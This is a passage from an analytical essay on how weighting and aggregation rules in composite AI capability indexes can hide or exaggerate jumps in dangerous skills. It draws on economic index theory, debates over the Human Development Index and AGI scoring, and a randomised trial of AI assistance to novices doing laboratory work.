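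Some of that movement is sampling noise, because each question got only 20 attempts with the invented words and 20 without. After Zhang and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise, the median corrected figure is about .04, still roughly six times the net change. The changes were also concentrated in a few questions. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the model Mistral-Large-3 lost three points overall but 53 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions.

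These figures compare each model with itself, so they don't show how much individual scores move between one model and the next. The same calculation works for successive models, though. If $\delta_i$ is the change on item $i$ and there are $N$ items, the net change and the item-level movement are

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i \qquad\qquad \text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\delta_i|$$

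When the second number is much larger than the size of the first, gains and losses are cancelling out. This check would miss skill D in the invented table, because all four skills improve from M3 to M4 and both numbers are .21. To find D, an evaluator has to look at the largest gains separately. Zhang and colleagues average the worst tenth to examine losses, and an evaluator worried about dangerous abilities could average the best tenth. But picking out the largest gains also picks out lucky results. Reynolds describes how to avoid this by choosing the items using half of the attempts and measuring the change using the other half.

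### How much weight a jump needs

In the invented table, skill D rises by .05 from M2 to M3 and by .55 from M3 to M4, while the other skills gain .10 each time. If a composite gives D a weight of $w$ and divides the rest among the other skills, it rises by $.10 - .05w$ from M2 to M3 and by $.10 + .45w$ from M3 to M4.

| Weight on D | M2 to M3 | M3 to M4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .0500 | .5500 | 11 |
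| .25 | .0875 | .2125 | 2.4 |
| .05 | .0975 | .1225 | 1.26 |
| .01 | .0995 | .1045 | 1.05 |

The step at M4 is at least twice the size of the one before it only if D has a weight of about .18 or more. At a weight of .01, the two steps differ by .005. On a test of 1,000 independent questions, a score near the middle of the scale has a standard error of about .016, so nobody could tell that difference from chance.

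A small weight can even make a jump look like a decline. For example, if D has a weight of .05, a specialised model that gains .55 on D but loses .03 on every other skill gets a lower composite score than its predecessor.

A very large weight on D makes its jump look more general than it is. A composite made only of D shows an elevenfold acceleration, and anyone who reads it as a measure of general AI progress would be wrong about the other three skills.

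### Old weights and new weights

Weights can also go out of date. The price indexes described earlier hold a basket of goods fixed and let prices change. To measure growth in output, economists swap the roles, holding prices fixed and letting quantities change. An index of AI progress is of this second kind. The three standard formulas are

$$Q_L = \frac{\sum p^0 q^1}{\sum p^0 q^0} \qquad\qquad Q_P = \frac{\sum p^1 q^1}{\sum p^1 q^0} \qquad\qquad Q_F = \sqrt{Q_L\,Q_P}$$

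The Laspeyres index $Q_L$ uses the old prices to value both periods, and the Paasche index $Q_P$ uses the new ones. The Fisher index $Q_F$ is a compromise between the two, calculated as their geometric mean. Diewert recommends it for consumer prices.

For AI abilities, a model's score on each skill can serve as the quantity. The closest equivalent of a price is how much good or harm one more point would do, which can change a great deal as models improve. An attacker may find a model that completes 15% of the tasks in D nearly useless, but may find it worth planning an operation around one that completes 70%.

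Suppose skills A, B and C always have a weight of 1, while D has a weight of 0.2 up to and including M3 and a weight of 3 from M4 onward. The total then grows from one model to the next as follows.

| Prices used | M2 to M3 | M3 to M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices (D at .2) | 20% | 22% |
| New prices (D at 3) | 25% | 87% |

There is no visible jump at the old prices, but growth more than triples at the new ones. The Fisher index for the step from M3 to M4 is 51%. All of these figures come from the same scores. D makes up less than 2% of M3's total value at the old prices and half of M4's at the new ones.

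In an ordinary economy, old prices usually give a higher growth figure than new prices, because the goods whose output grows fastest, such as computers, tend to get cheaper. A dangerous ability may instead become more important per point as it improves, so old weights would understate the change.

Official statisticians have not settled on one formula. The US Commerce Department switched to Fisher's index for its real output figures in 1996 (Whelan, 2000, *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*). It also chains the results, linking each period's comparison to the next. Statistics Canada's *The Canadian Consumer Price Index Reference Paper* describes a fixed basket of the Laspeyres type for combining categories of goods. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* explains a practical drawback of the American method, which is that real output no longer equals the sum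 of its parts. A composite AI score built the same way would make it harder to state how much of a rise came from skill D.

The Paasche and Fisher indexes would also show the jump too late for early warning. On the day M4 appears, an evaluator has only the old weights, because the new ones depend on what people go on to do with the model. The evaluator could avoid the delay by deciding in advance how much weight D would get at .70, but that requires a forecast of harm instead of a record of use.

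### Weights nobody chose

Giving every benchmark the same weight can still hide a jump, because each skill's weight then depends on how many benchmarks test it. If skills A, B and C each have three benchmarks and D has one, a plain average of the ten gives D a weight of .10, and the step at M4 is only 1.5 times the previous step. Tests of dangerous skills are often hard to build or publish, so they could easily be outnumbered.

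Published weights show how much each capability counts toward an index, but the reader may still have to add them up to see how much depends on one benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* lists the weights for six indexes of professional work. The benchmarking firm bases these weights on how often each capability appears in real tasks. The Legal Index gives 30% to legal knowledge and 15% to avoiding invented citations. A single benchmark, AA-Omniscience, measures both, so it supplies 45% of the index.

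The same capability can also have very different weights in different indexes. "Agentic tool use", which means completing workflows across business software, counts for 35% of the firm's Strategy & Ops Index and 5% of its Legal Index. If tool use jumped as skill D does and everything else gained .10 per model, the Strategy & Ops Index would rise 3.1 times as much at the jump as in the previous step, and the Legal Index 1.26 times as much. Each index would correctly describe progress for its profession. But weights based on how often people use a skill are a poor guide to danger, since a skill that matters in one task out of a thousand could still cause most of the harm.

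The spread of scores on a task creates another hidden weight. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, illustrate this by replacing some of the correct answers in a task's answer key with random ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the key survives (this $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the exponent above), a model that used to score $s$ now scores, on average,

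$$s' = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)p$$

where $p$ is the score that random answers produce. The models keep their order on that task, but the gaps between them shrink to a fraction $\alpha$ of their former size. When half the key is random, the gain on D at M4 falls from .55 to .275, just as if someone had halved D's weight. An answer key with many accidental errors would have much the same effect.

Normalisation, which means putting different scores on a common scale before averaging them, changes the weights again. One common method rescales each skill so that the lowest model gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Skill A ranges from .50 to .90 in the invented table, so rescaling multiplies its gains by 2.5. Skill D ranges from .05 to .80, so its gains grow by only a third. D has the wider range mainly because it jumped, so the jump itself reduces D's weight. Adding a new model can also change the rescaled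 scores of earlier ones. M3's score on D drops from 1 to .15 when M4 is added, because M3 is no longer the highest.

Another method divides every score by a reference model's score. The choice of reference model greatly affects how sudden M4's jump looks, even when all four skills then get equal weight.

| How the evaluator builds the composite | Step at M4, as a multiple of the step before |
|---|---|
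| Average of the raw scores | 2.4 |
| Rescale each skill from 0 to 1 across the five models | 1.8 |
| Divide each score by M1's | 6.6 |
| Divide each score by M5's | 2.4 |

Dividing by M1's score of .05 on skill D multiplies every gain on D by twenty, while gains on skill A are only doubled. A jump from a very low starting score therefore dominates the composite score, whether or not the skill matters.

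Computer engineers met this problem decades ago, when they compared machines by their speed relative to a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace showed in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986) that averaging such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions. Suppose one model scores .80 on skill A and .10 on skill D, and another scores .40 and .20. Relative to the first model, the second scores .5 and 2, an average of 1.25, so it looks 25% better. Relative to the second model, the first scores 2 and .5, so it looks 25% better instead. Fleming and Wallace recommended the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking whichever reference is used. In this example it gives a tie. But it also changes how far strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

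### Diverse tests and unstable totals

Ranking the models on each task and combining the ranks avoids the problem of units, but the result can then depend on which other models are in the comparison. Zhang and Hardt apply Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to benchmarks. It implies that no method based only on rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, including that adding a third model should not change the order of two others. In their example, three models are ranked on nine tasks, and two tie for first place. Adding a fourth model breaks the tie, although the original three stay in the same order on every task.

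Zhang and Hardt also measured how far such irrelevant changes could disturb real benchmarks, by searching seven benchmarks that average scores for the pattern of random answers that would disrupt the final ranking most. They then measured each benchmark's diversity, or how much the ranking of models differs from task to task. The more diverse benchmarks were much less stable. Across the benchmarks and some artificial comparison cases, the correlation between diversity and instability was .96 or .77, depending on how they measured the change in ranking.

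The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes commonsense questions, mathematics and science, was among the most diverse. In the worst case, a model moved 86% of the way from one end of its ranking to the other. Even with at least half of every answer key intact, a model could move 45% of the way. These results come from a deliberate search for large shifts, so ordinary errors would usually have smaller effects. They do suggest that the broad composites people want as summaries of AI progress are also the ones whose results depend most on their weights.

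Two composites can be highly correlated even when only one of them shows a jump, because two series that both rise over time will nearly always correlate strongly, even if their individual steps differ. In the invented table, the composite that gives D a weight of .25 and the one that gives it .01 have a correlation of .99 across the five models, but the step at M4 is 2.4 times the previous one in the first and 1.05 times in the second. Index builders sometimes defend their weights by showing that other weights give highly correlated results, but this is weak reassurance for anyone looking for jumps.

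### Stating what one skill is worth in terms of another

In *Mashup Indices of Development*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) makes a similar complaint about indexes that rank countries. He uses "mashup index" to mean a composite whose designer is free to choose almost everything about it, with little guidance from theory. He asks designers to state the trade-offs in terms of what they originally measured, because readers can't easily tell from the published weights on rescaled components how much a year of life or a year of school counts.

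Ravallion's main example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. He calculated that in the 2010 version, an extra year of life expectancy counted as much as about 50 cents of yearly income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. He pointed out in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that a poor country with a collapsing health system could still improve its score through a little economic growth.

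Members of the team behind the index replied that it was never a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-offs don't express anyone's values. Ravallion answered that a trade-off is the value an index gives to one thing relative to another, whatever its designers intended. His position is more convincing because people use the ranking either way. But sensible trade-offs don't guarantee a sensible index. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, a reply in an economics journal, argues that Ravallion's preferred alternative has better trade-offs than the official index but ranks countries less plausibly.

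Suppose the composite is a weighted average of AI scores, with a weight of .01 on D and .33 each on A, B and C. A change in A then moves the composite 33 times as much as an equal change in D, so D's jump from .15 to .70 has the same effect as a rise of .017 in A. An evaluator who had to publish that comparison next to the composite would probably reconsider the weights, or at least stop using the composite to look for danger.

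### Weighting skills by expected harm

If the purpose of a composite is to track danger, the natural weight for a skill is the extra harm that one more point of it would cause. Let $j$ stand for a type of attack, $n_j$ for the number of attempts per year, $h_j$ for the damage if an attempt succeeds, and $P_j$ for its probability of success. The weight on skill $i$, whose score is $s_i$, is then

$$w_i = \sum_j n_j\,h_j\,\frac{\partial P_j}{\partial s_i}$$

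The last term is how much the chance of success rises when the skill improves a little. Suppose criminals attempt one type of fraud 100 times a year, and each success costs \$1 million. Suppose also that someone attempts one type of attack on infrastructure once every ten years, and a success would cost \$10 billion. If a small improvement in a skill raises both chances of success equally, the infrastructure attack contributes ten times as much as the fraud to the skill's weight, although it is attempted a thousand times less often.

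All three quantities are hard to estimate. The number of attempts will change if better models attract more attackers, and the formula ignores this. The effect of a skill on success depends on the attacker's other skills and on how good the model already is, so a weight that is right at M3 may be badly wrong at M4. If D does little harm below .50 and a great deal above it, any weight estimated from M1, M2 and M3 will be close to zero.

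Ravallion discusses several sources of weights for development indexes, but most of them work poorly for combining AI capability scores. An analyst can estimate weights from past outcomes, for example by checking which business regulations went with slower growth, but there have been too few AI-assisted catastrophes to do this for dangerous AI abilities. The Worldwide Governance Indicators use a statistical model that gives more weight to sources that agree with one another. This makes sense when the sources all measure the same hidden quantity, but it would give less weight to a dangerous skill whose score moves independently of the others.

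That leaves judgement, from experts or the public. The biosecurity survey by the Forecasting Research Institute comes close to providing one harm weight. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI matches top virologists. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that rise means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. The estimate is extremely rough, and part of the rise may reflect other changes the experts expected by the time AI got that far. It also covers only one ability at one skill level, and a composite would need many such estimates.

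No single organisation knows enough to set the weights. Security agencies are best placed to judge who might attempt an attack, while developers and independent testers can measure how much a model helps. Developers should probably not set the weights alone, since a low weight could spare them the cost of new safeguards. The public and its representatives should decide how to compare deaths with financial losses. Decancq and Lugo argue in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* that weights should be explicit, reflect the trade-offs they create and respect people's preferences. For dangerous abilities, those people include everyone who would be harmed.

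People don't have to agree on exact weights for a composite to be useful. In *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2018) propose agreeing only on a minimum and a maximum for each weight, then checking whether a conclusion holds throughout that range. If everyone accepts a weight for D between .05 and .50, the step at M4 is between 1.26 and 4.3 times the previous one. Progress was therefore faster at M4 under every permitted weight, but it was at least twice as fast only if D's weight is above about .18, so people who disagree about that second claim are disagreeing about how much D matters.

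An evaluator can also report every skill separately instead of combining them, which Ravallion calls a dashboard. Skill D's jump is then obvious. With hundreds of skills, however, some scores will jump by chance. If each of 500 skills has a 1% chance of a false alarm, each new model will set off about five on average. Rough estimates of harm would be enough to choose a shorter list of skills to watch, even if the estimates are too uncertain to use as weights in a composite.

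## Whether strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another

A weighted average gives each point of a skill the same value, whatever the model's other scores are. With equal weights, a model that gains ten points on skill A and loses ten on skill D keeps the same composite score. This is harmless if the two skills are interchangeable, but misleading if an attack can't succeed without D. Different weights don't solve the problem, because they only change the rate at which A makes up for D. Reynolds argues that this is acceptable in an index that merely describes a model, but not when the intended use has a bottleneck. For example, a lawyer can't accept an untraceable citation because the model is good at arithmetic.

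*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that make long videos, gives an example with three quality scores. One system scores .6 on all three, and another scores 1, .75 and .05. Both have an arithmetic mean of .6, although the second nearly fails one requirement. The benchmark therefore uses the geometric mean, which is .600 for the first system and .335 for the second.

### One formula for many rules

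Averages, geometric means, minimums and maximums are all cases of one formula, the generalised mean:

$$M_r = \left(\sum_i w_i\,x_i^{\,r}\right)^{1/r}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on skill $i$, the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $r$ controls how much strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. At $r = 1$ the formula is the arithmetic average. As $r$ falls, low scores matter more. As $r$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for four equally weighted skills is the fourth root of the product of their scores. The result approaches the lowest score as $r$ goes to minus infinity and the highest score as $r$ goes to plus infinity.

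The effect of $r$ is easiest to see as an exchange rate. For small changes, the number of points of A that make up for one lost point of D is

$$\frac{w_D}{w_A}\left(\frac{x_A}{x_D}\right)^{1-r}$$

In the invented table, M3 scores .70 on A and .15 on D. With equal weights, a one-point gain on D raises M3's combined score as much as a gain on A of one point under the arithmetic mean, 4.7 points under the geometric mean, and about 22 points under the harmonic mean ($r = -1$).

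Economists measure how easily one skill can substitute for another with the elasticity of substitution, which equals $1/(1-r)$ for $r$ below 1. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two skills changes when their exchange rate changes by 1%. The elasticity is infinite for the arithmetic average, 1 for the geometric mean, one half for the harmonic mean and 0 for the minimum. Above $r = 1$, uneven skills get a higher combined score than even skills with the same average, and the elasticity loses its usual meaning.

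With equal weights, the five invented models get these composite scores. The last column divides the gain at M4 by the gain at M3.

| Rule | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | Step at M4, as a multiple of the step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | .50 | .60 | .70 | .80 | .90 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | .31 | .40 | .49 | .70 | .80 | 2.4 |
| Geometric mean | .23 | .33 | .42 | .70 | .80 | 3.0 |
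| Minimum | .05 | .10 | .15 | .60 | .70 | 9 |
| Product | .003 | .012 | .032 | .235 | .403 | 10 |

The maximum does not jump, because D never overtakes A, the strongest skill. If D had jumped to .95 instead of .70, the maximum would have risen by .25. The minimum makes a large jump, but a smaller one than D's, because C becomes the weakest skill once D passes .60.

A model that scores .80 on all four skills gets .80 from every generalised mean but .41 from the product, so the product is not a generalised mean. The product and the geometric mean always rank models in the same order, because the product is the fourth power of the geometric mean, but they give different sizes for the jump between models. M4's product is more than seven times M3's, while its geometric mean is 1.7 times M3's. The geometric mean describes a typical skill. If the skills are the stages of an attack, the product is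 the better guide to harm because it is closer to the chance that the whole attack works.

### Attacks that need every stage

The standard economic model of such a chain comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned in the cold. Kremer gives each worker a quality $q$, the share of the product's value that survives the worker's task on average. A $q$ of .95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5% of its value. Leaving out machinery and other capital, the expected output of $n$ tasks is

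$$E(y) = nB\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

where $B$ is the output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. As in the ten-step example, small differences in skill produce large differences in output, which Kremer used to help explain the enormous gaps in productivity between rich and poor countries.

When scores are multiplied, improving one task also raises the product more if the other tasks go well. In the invented table, each extra point on D adds .06 points to M1's product but .34 points to M4's. In Kremer's model, firms whose other workers are already good bid the most for a good worker. By the same reasoning, an AI model that fixes one weak stage would help a group that is competent at everything else far more than a group that is weak throughout.

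A jump in one skill can also be a false alarm. Suppose skill A stays at .05 for every model while B, C and D develop as before. M4's product is then .0147, so even after D's leap the attack has only a 1.5% chance of success. Yet the arithmetic mean would show a sharper jump than in the original table, because its step at M4 is now three times the previous step instead of 2.4 times. An evaluator still should not ignore D's leap, because A is now the only serious obstacle. If A later rose to .80, the chance of success would go from 1.5% to 23.5%.

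These calculations depend on two of Kremer's assumptions. One is that mistakes in different tasks are independent. A real model may succeed at every stage against the same poorly defended targets and fail against the rest. If M3 succeeds at A, B and C on every target where it succeeds at D, its chance of completing the attack is .15, nearly five times the product. The minimum is therefore the highest end-to-end success rate that the separate scores allow. The chance falls to zero if M3 never succeeds at all four tasks on the same target.

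Reynolds raises a related objection to multiplying results from separate studies. The correct formula for two stages is

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

where the last term is the chance of completing B after completing A. Testers who measure B separately usually provide a clean starting point, which may be easier or harder than the state in which the model would leave the target after A. Only end-to-end tests, such as complete runs of a cyber range, measure the chain directly.

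Kremer also assumes that several mediocre workers can't replace one good worker within a chain. Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, adds a second kind of job, where two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent one. Some stages of an attack are probably like this, since an attacker can run a mediocre model many times. Suppose the attacker gets ten independent tries, as in the ten-step example, but at each stage and with no penalty for failures. The chance of completing all four stages is .39 for M1, .65 for M2, .80 for M3 and almost 1 for M4. The gain from M3 to M4 is only about 1.3 times the gain from M2 to M3, so the jump nearly disappears, and the danger appears much earlier.

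Whether an attacker gets those tries depends on the stage. Guessing at a weakness in a copy of some software uses only computing time, but a failed attempt inside a company's network may alert the defenders, and a failed laboratory step may use up scarce materials. Kremer's version with successive stages has a milder form of error-checking. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. Checking between stages prevents further work on a spoiled canvas, so less effort is wasted before another attempt, although the canvas is still lost.

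### Alternative routes and outside help

The maximum suits a different situation, in which each skill is a complete route to the same harm. An attacker who wants a company's files might steal a password, exploit a software flaw or trick an employee, and needs only one of these to work. If the attacker can try just one route, the best skill determines the danger. If the attacker can try all four independently, the chance that at least one works is

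$$1 - \prod_i (1 - x_i)$$

This gives .80 for M1, .89 for M2, .95 for M3 and .99 for M4. The jump in D hardly matters because the attacker already had good alternatives.

*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* models both patterns to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. Where inputs depend on one another, one problem in the chain can reduce output substantially. Where buyers can easily switch between products, the most productive firms affect the total disproportionately. An economy can have both patterns at once, and so can an attack. Suppose an attacker can enter a network through either A or B, and then needs both C and D. No single value of $r$ describes this structure. The chance of success is the higher of A and B, multiplied by C and D, which is .02 for M2, .05 for M3 and .34 for M4.

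An attacker can also get help with a missing skill. If an accomplice can complete stage D 70% of the time, the attacker will use the model for D only if it succeeds more often, so the relevant score for D is the higher of the two success rates.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, model alone | .003 | .012 | .032 | .235 | .403 |
| Product, with the accomplice | .042 | .084 | .147 | .235 | .403 |

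With the accomplice, the chance of success rises steadily, and D's leap at M4 affects only attackers who lack the accomplice. A second AI model could take the accomplice's place, so an evaluator who tests each model separately may underestimate what an attacker can do by combining a strong general model with a specialised one.

### What happened when the United Nations changed its rule

The Human Development Index shows how limiting substitution can backfire. Until 2010 it was the arithmetic average of its three rescaled scores, so a country could make up for short lives with more money. That year the United Nations switched to the geometric mean, in order to stop treating the three as perfect substitutes. (In terms of actual dollars they never quite were, because the index used the logarithm of income.)

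Ravallion (2011) calculated in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* that the switch lowered the index's value for a year of life, measured in income, in all but eight of 169 countries. Zimbabwe's value, the figure of about 50 cents mentioned earlier, was less than 0.3% of the country's average income. Average income in the richest country was 460 times that in the poorest, but the index's value for a year of life was more than 17,000 times as high.

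The exchange-rate formula explains this result. The geometric mean gives the most value per point to a country's lowest score. Zimbabwe's lowest score by far was income, so a tiny rise in income was a large proportional improvement. The United Nations wanted to make it harder for income to stand in for health, but in the poorest countries the change made it easier. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, also criticises the new formula because a given gain in life expectancy adds more to the index of a rich and educated country than to that of a poor one with the same life expectancy. Under the old formula, it added the same amount in every country.

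In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) accepts that perfect substitution was a flaw but argues that the United Nations could have removed it with less damage. He prefers Satya Chakravarty's index, which raises each score to a power before averaging, so that the weight on life expectancy doesn't depend on income. He adds that defenders who dismiss the index's trade-offs can't also present limited substitution as an improvement, because the degree of substitution is a fact about trade-offs. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, which found Chakravarty's rankings less sensible than the official ones, traces the faults of both indexes to particular assumptions and describes how to build an index without them.

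Changing the formula partway through a series also creates false movements in the scores. Ravallion found that the new formula, applied to the same data, substantially lowered the scores of countries with low human development, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Suppose an evaluator of the invented models used the arithmetic mean up to M2 and the geometric mean from M3. The composite would rise only from .40 at M2 to .42 at M3, and progress would seem to have almost stopped.

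### The dispute over averaging general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of an "AGI score". GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

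Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average can hide a total lack of memory behind a high mathematics score. He recalculated the scores so that strengths made up less for weaknesses, using an earlier version of the data in which GPT-5 scored 58%. He also proposed a composite score that averages the results over all values of $r$ from −1 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
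|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean ($r = 1$) | 27% | 58% |
| $r = 0.5$ | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($r = 0$) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean ($r = -1$) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over $r$ from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's 16% is largely the result of how Fourati handled zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with one millionth. If he had used one hundredth, GPT-5 would have scored about 39%. No test could tell those two levels of memory apart, but the choice between them changes the composite by 23 points.

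The same sensitivity can create a very large jump. Fourati simulated a possible successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% on memory storage. The arithmetic mean would rise three points to 61%, while the geometric mean, by his formula, would rise from 16% to about 55%. More than half of the geometric mean's gain would come from raising the memory score from 0% to 1%. If memory is essential, the successor might be far more useful than GPT-5, but the size of the jump is a poor measure of how much more useful.

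Fourati argues that his composite agrees better with hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scores 24% on it, and versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This is weak evidence, because a model's percentage depends on how hard the test's designers made the questions, and two low numbers can agree by accident. Averaging over $r$ also does not settle how far one ability can replace another. For GPT-5, the half of the range where $r$ is below zero contributes almost nothing, because the model scored zero on one ability.

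Fourati's other example has no zeros and gives a fairer idea of how much the rule matters. It uses 17 published benchmark scores for several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Between these two models, the arithmetic mean rises from 55 to 72, and the geometric mean rises from 36 to 67, nearly twice as much. The highest score rises only from 91.5 to 95, while the lowest, which for both models is on a set of very hard competition mathematics problems, rises from 0.5 to 23.4. A commentator could use the same 17 scores to describe Gemini 3 Pro as a modest or a dramatic improvement.

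The two sides disagree less than their different scores might make it seem. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that their total could mislead, since a system that scored 90% but had no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts and recommend publishing all ten scores. But each of those scores is itself an average. Fourati shows that GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% when the skills within it are combined with a geometric mean, because GPT-5 scored zero at adapting to unstated rules.

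Other proposals mix averages with minimum requirements. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten scores with a weighted geometric mean but also requires minimum scores for each level of autonomy. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares a system with a sample of people on ten faculties and shows the results as a profile. One of its examples is a system that beats the median person on all ten. This description aggregates the results by the minimum rule, because the system's weakest faculty determines whether it qualifies.

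For dangerous abilities, a stricter rule on substitution between skills isn't necessarily safer. A lopsided system can still be dangerous, and the low score a strict rule gives it could be falsely reassuring. This is true even though it makes sense not to call a system with no long-term memory "general". Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI and note that either could arrive before it. A composite score meant to track pandemic risk should restrict substitution only between the skills needed to make a pathogen.

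### How far rankings move

da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, tried 13 methods on ten invented countries with scores for emissions, material use, life expectancy, education and income. Countries with similar scores in every area moved by two places or fewer. Country C, with a high income and the worst possible environmental scores, ranged from first to last.

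That range exaggerates the effect of substitution. Only principal component analysis, a statistical method that picks out whatever varies most among the countries, put C first, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues included it as an example of what not to do. The other methods rank C between sixth and tenth, except for one that excludes C for failing an environmental minimum. The researchers also report rank correlations of .90 between the arithmetic and geometric means and .75 between the arithmetic mean and the minimum. Their published rankings give about .97 and .88, so these rules agree even more closely than reported.

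Every rule in the table of composites above ranks the five invented models in the same order. As with different weights, this agreement offers little reassurance to anyone looking for jumps, because the step at M4 is the same size as the one before it under the maximum but ten times as large under the product.

### Measuring substitution

How far one skill can replace another is partly an empirical question, which evaluators could investigate by changing one skill at a time. Suppose they block M3 from using skill D, perhaps by withholding a program that the skill depends on. If the task requires all four stages, the success rate falls from .032 to zero. If the skills are alternative routes and the model takes the best one, the rate stays at .70. Evaluators could also have an expert complete stage D for the model. If all four stages are required, this would raise the success rate from .032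 to .21, showing that D was the main bottleneck.

Evaluators could estimate $r$ and the weights statistically, by collecting skill scores and end-to-end results for many models and finding the values that fit best. But a model with equal scores on every skill gets the same composite for any $r$, so results from well-balanced models contain no information about substitution. Evaluators would need models with uneven skills, such as specialised models or ones in which they have deliberately weakened a skill. They would also need tasks that at least some models complete from start to finish.

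How much strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another may depend on the level of skill. Repeated attempts can make up for a stage that works half the time, but not for one that never works. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe an index, the Multidimensional Synthesis Indicator, that allows less substitution at low levels of achievement and more at high ones. For attacks, an estimate of $r$ from weak models could understate how much strong models can offset a weaker skill with a stronger one.

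Tools can also make up for some weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers compensate for missing long-term memory with very long inputs, such as giving the model an entire codebase to read each time, and for unreliable recall with search engines. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that long inputs take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Weak memory might therefore not matter in an attack that takes an hour, but could stop one that takes a month. Better tools for storing and retrieving notes would let a model with weak memory carry out longer attacks.

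Human help is just as variable. Reynolds points out that the share of errors human reviewers catch depends on their workload, incentives and information, so review doesn't multiply safety by a fixed amount. More capable models may also make more convincing mistakes. An attacker's accomplice has the same limitations, so evaluators can't measure the share of errors an accomplice catches with one model and reuse that figure for every later model.

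A new tool can therefore cause a jump without a new model. If someone releases a program that completes stage D 70% of the time, as the accomplice did, M3's chance of completing the attack immediately rises from .032 to .147. A developer who runs dangerous-capability tests only on new models would not notice the rise until it tested M4.

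## What biology and cyber tests show

The invented table gives a success rate for every stage of an attack, but in practice someone has to measure those rates. In biology, researchers have watched beginners use AI models in a laboratory. In cybersecurity, they have let models attack simulated networks without human help.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. Seventy-six could use only the internet, and the other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

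The tasks used harmless materials, but together they resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who marked the results did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. The results for single tasks look better for AI. Most of the percentages below are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

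| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (preliminary) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.

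After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this sort by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The upper limit is probably the most useful figure for policy, because it indicates that a tenfold increase is very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

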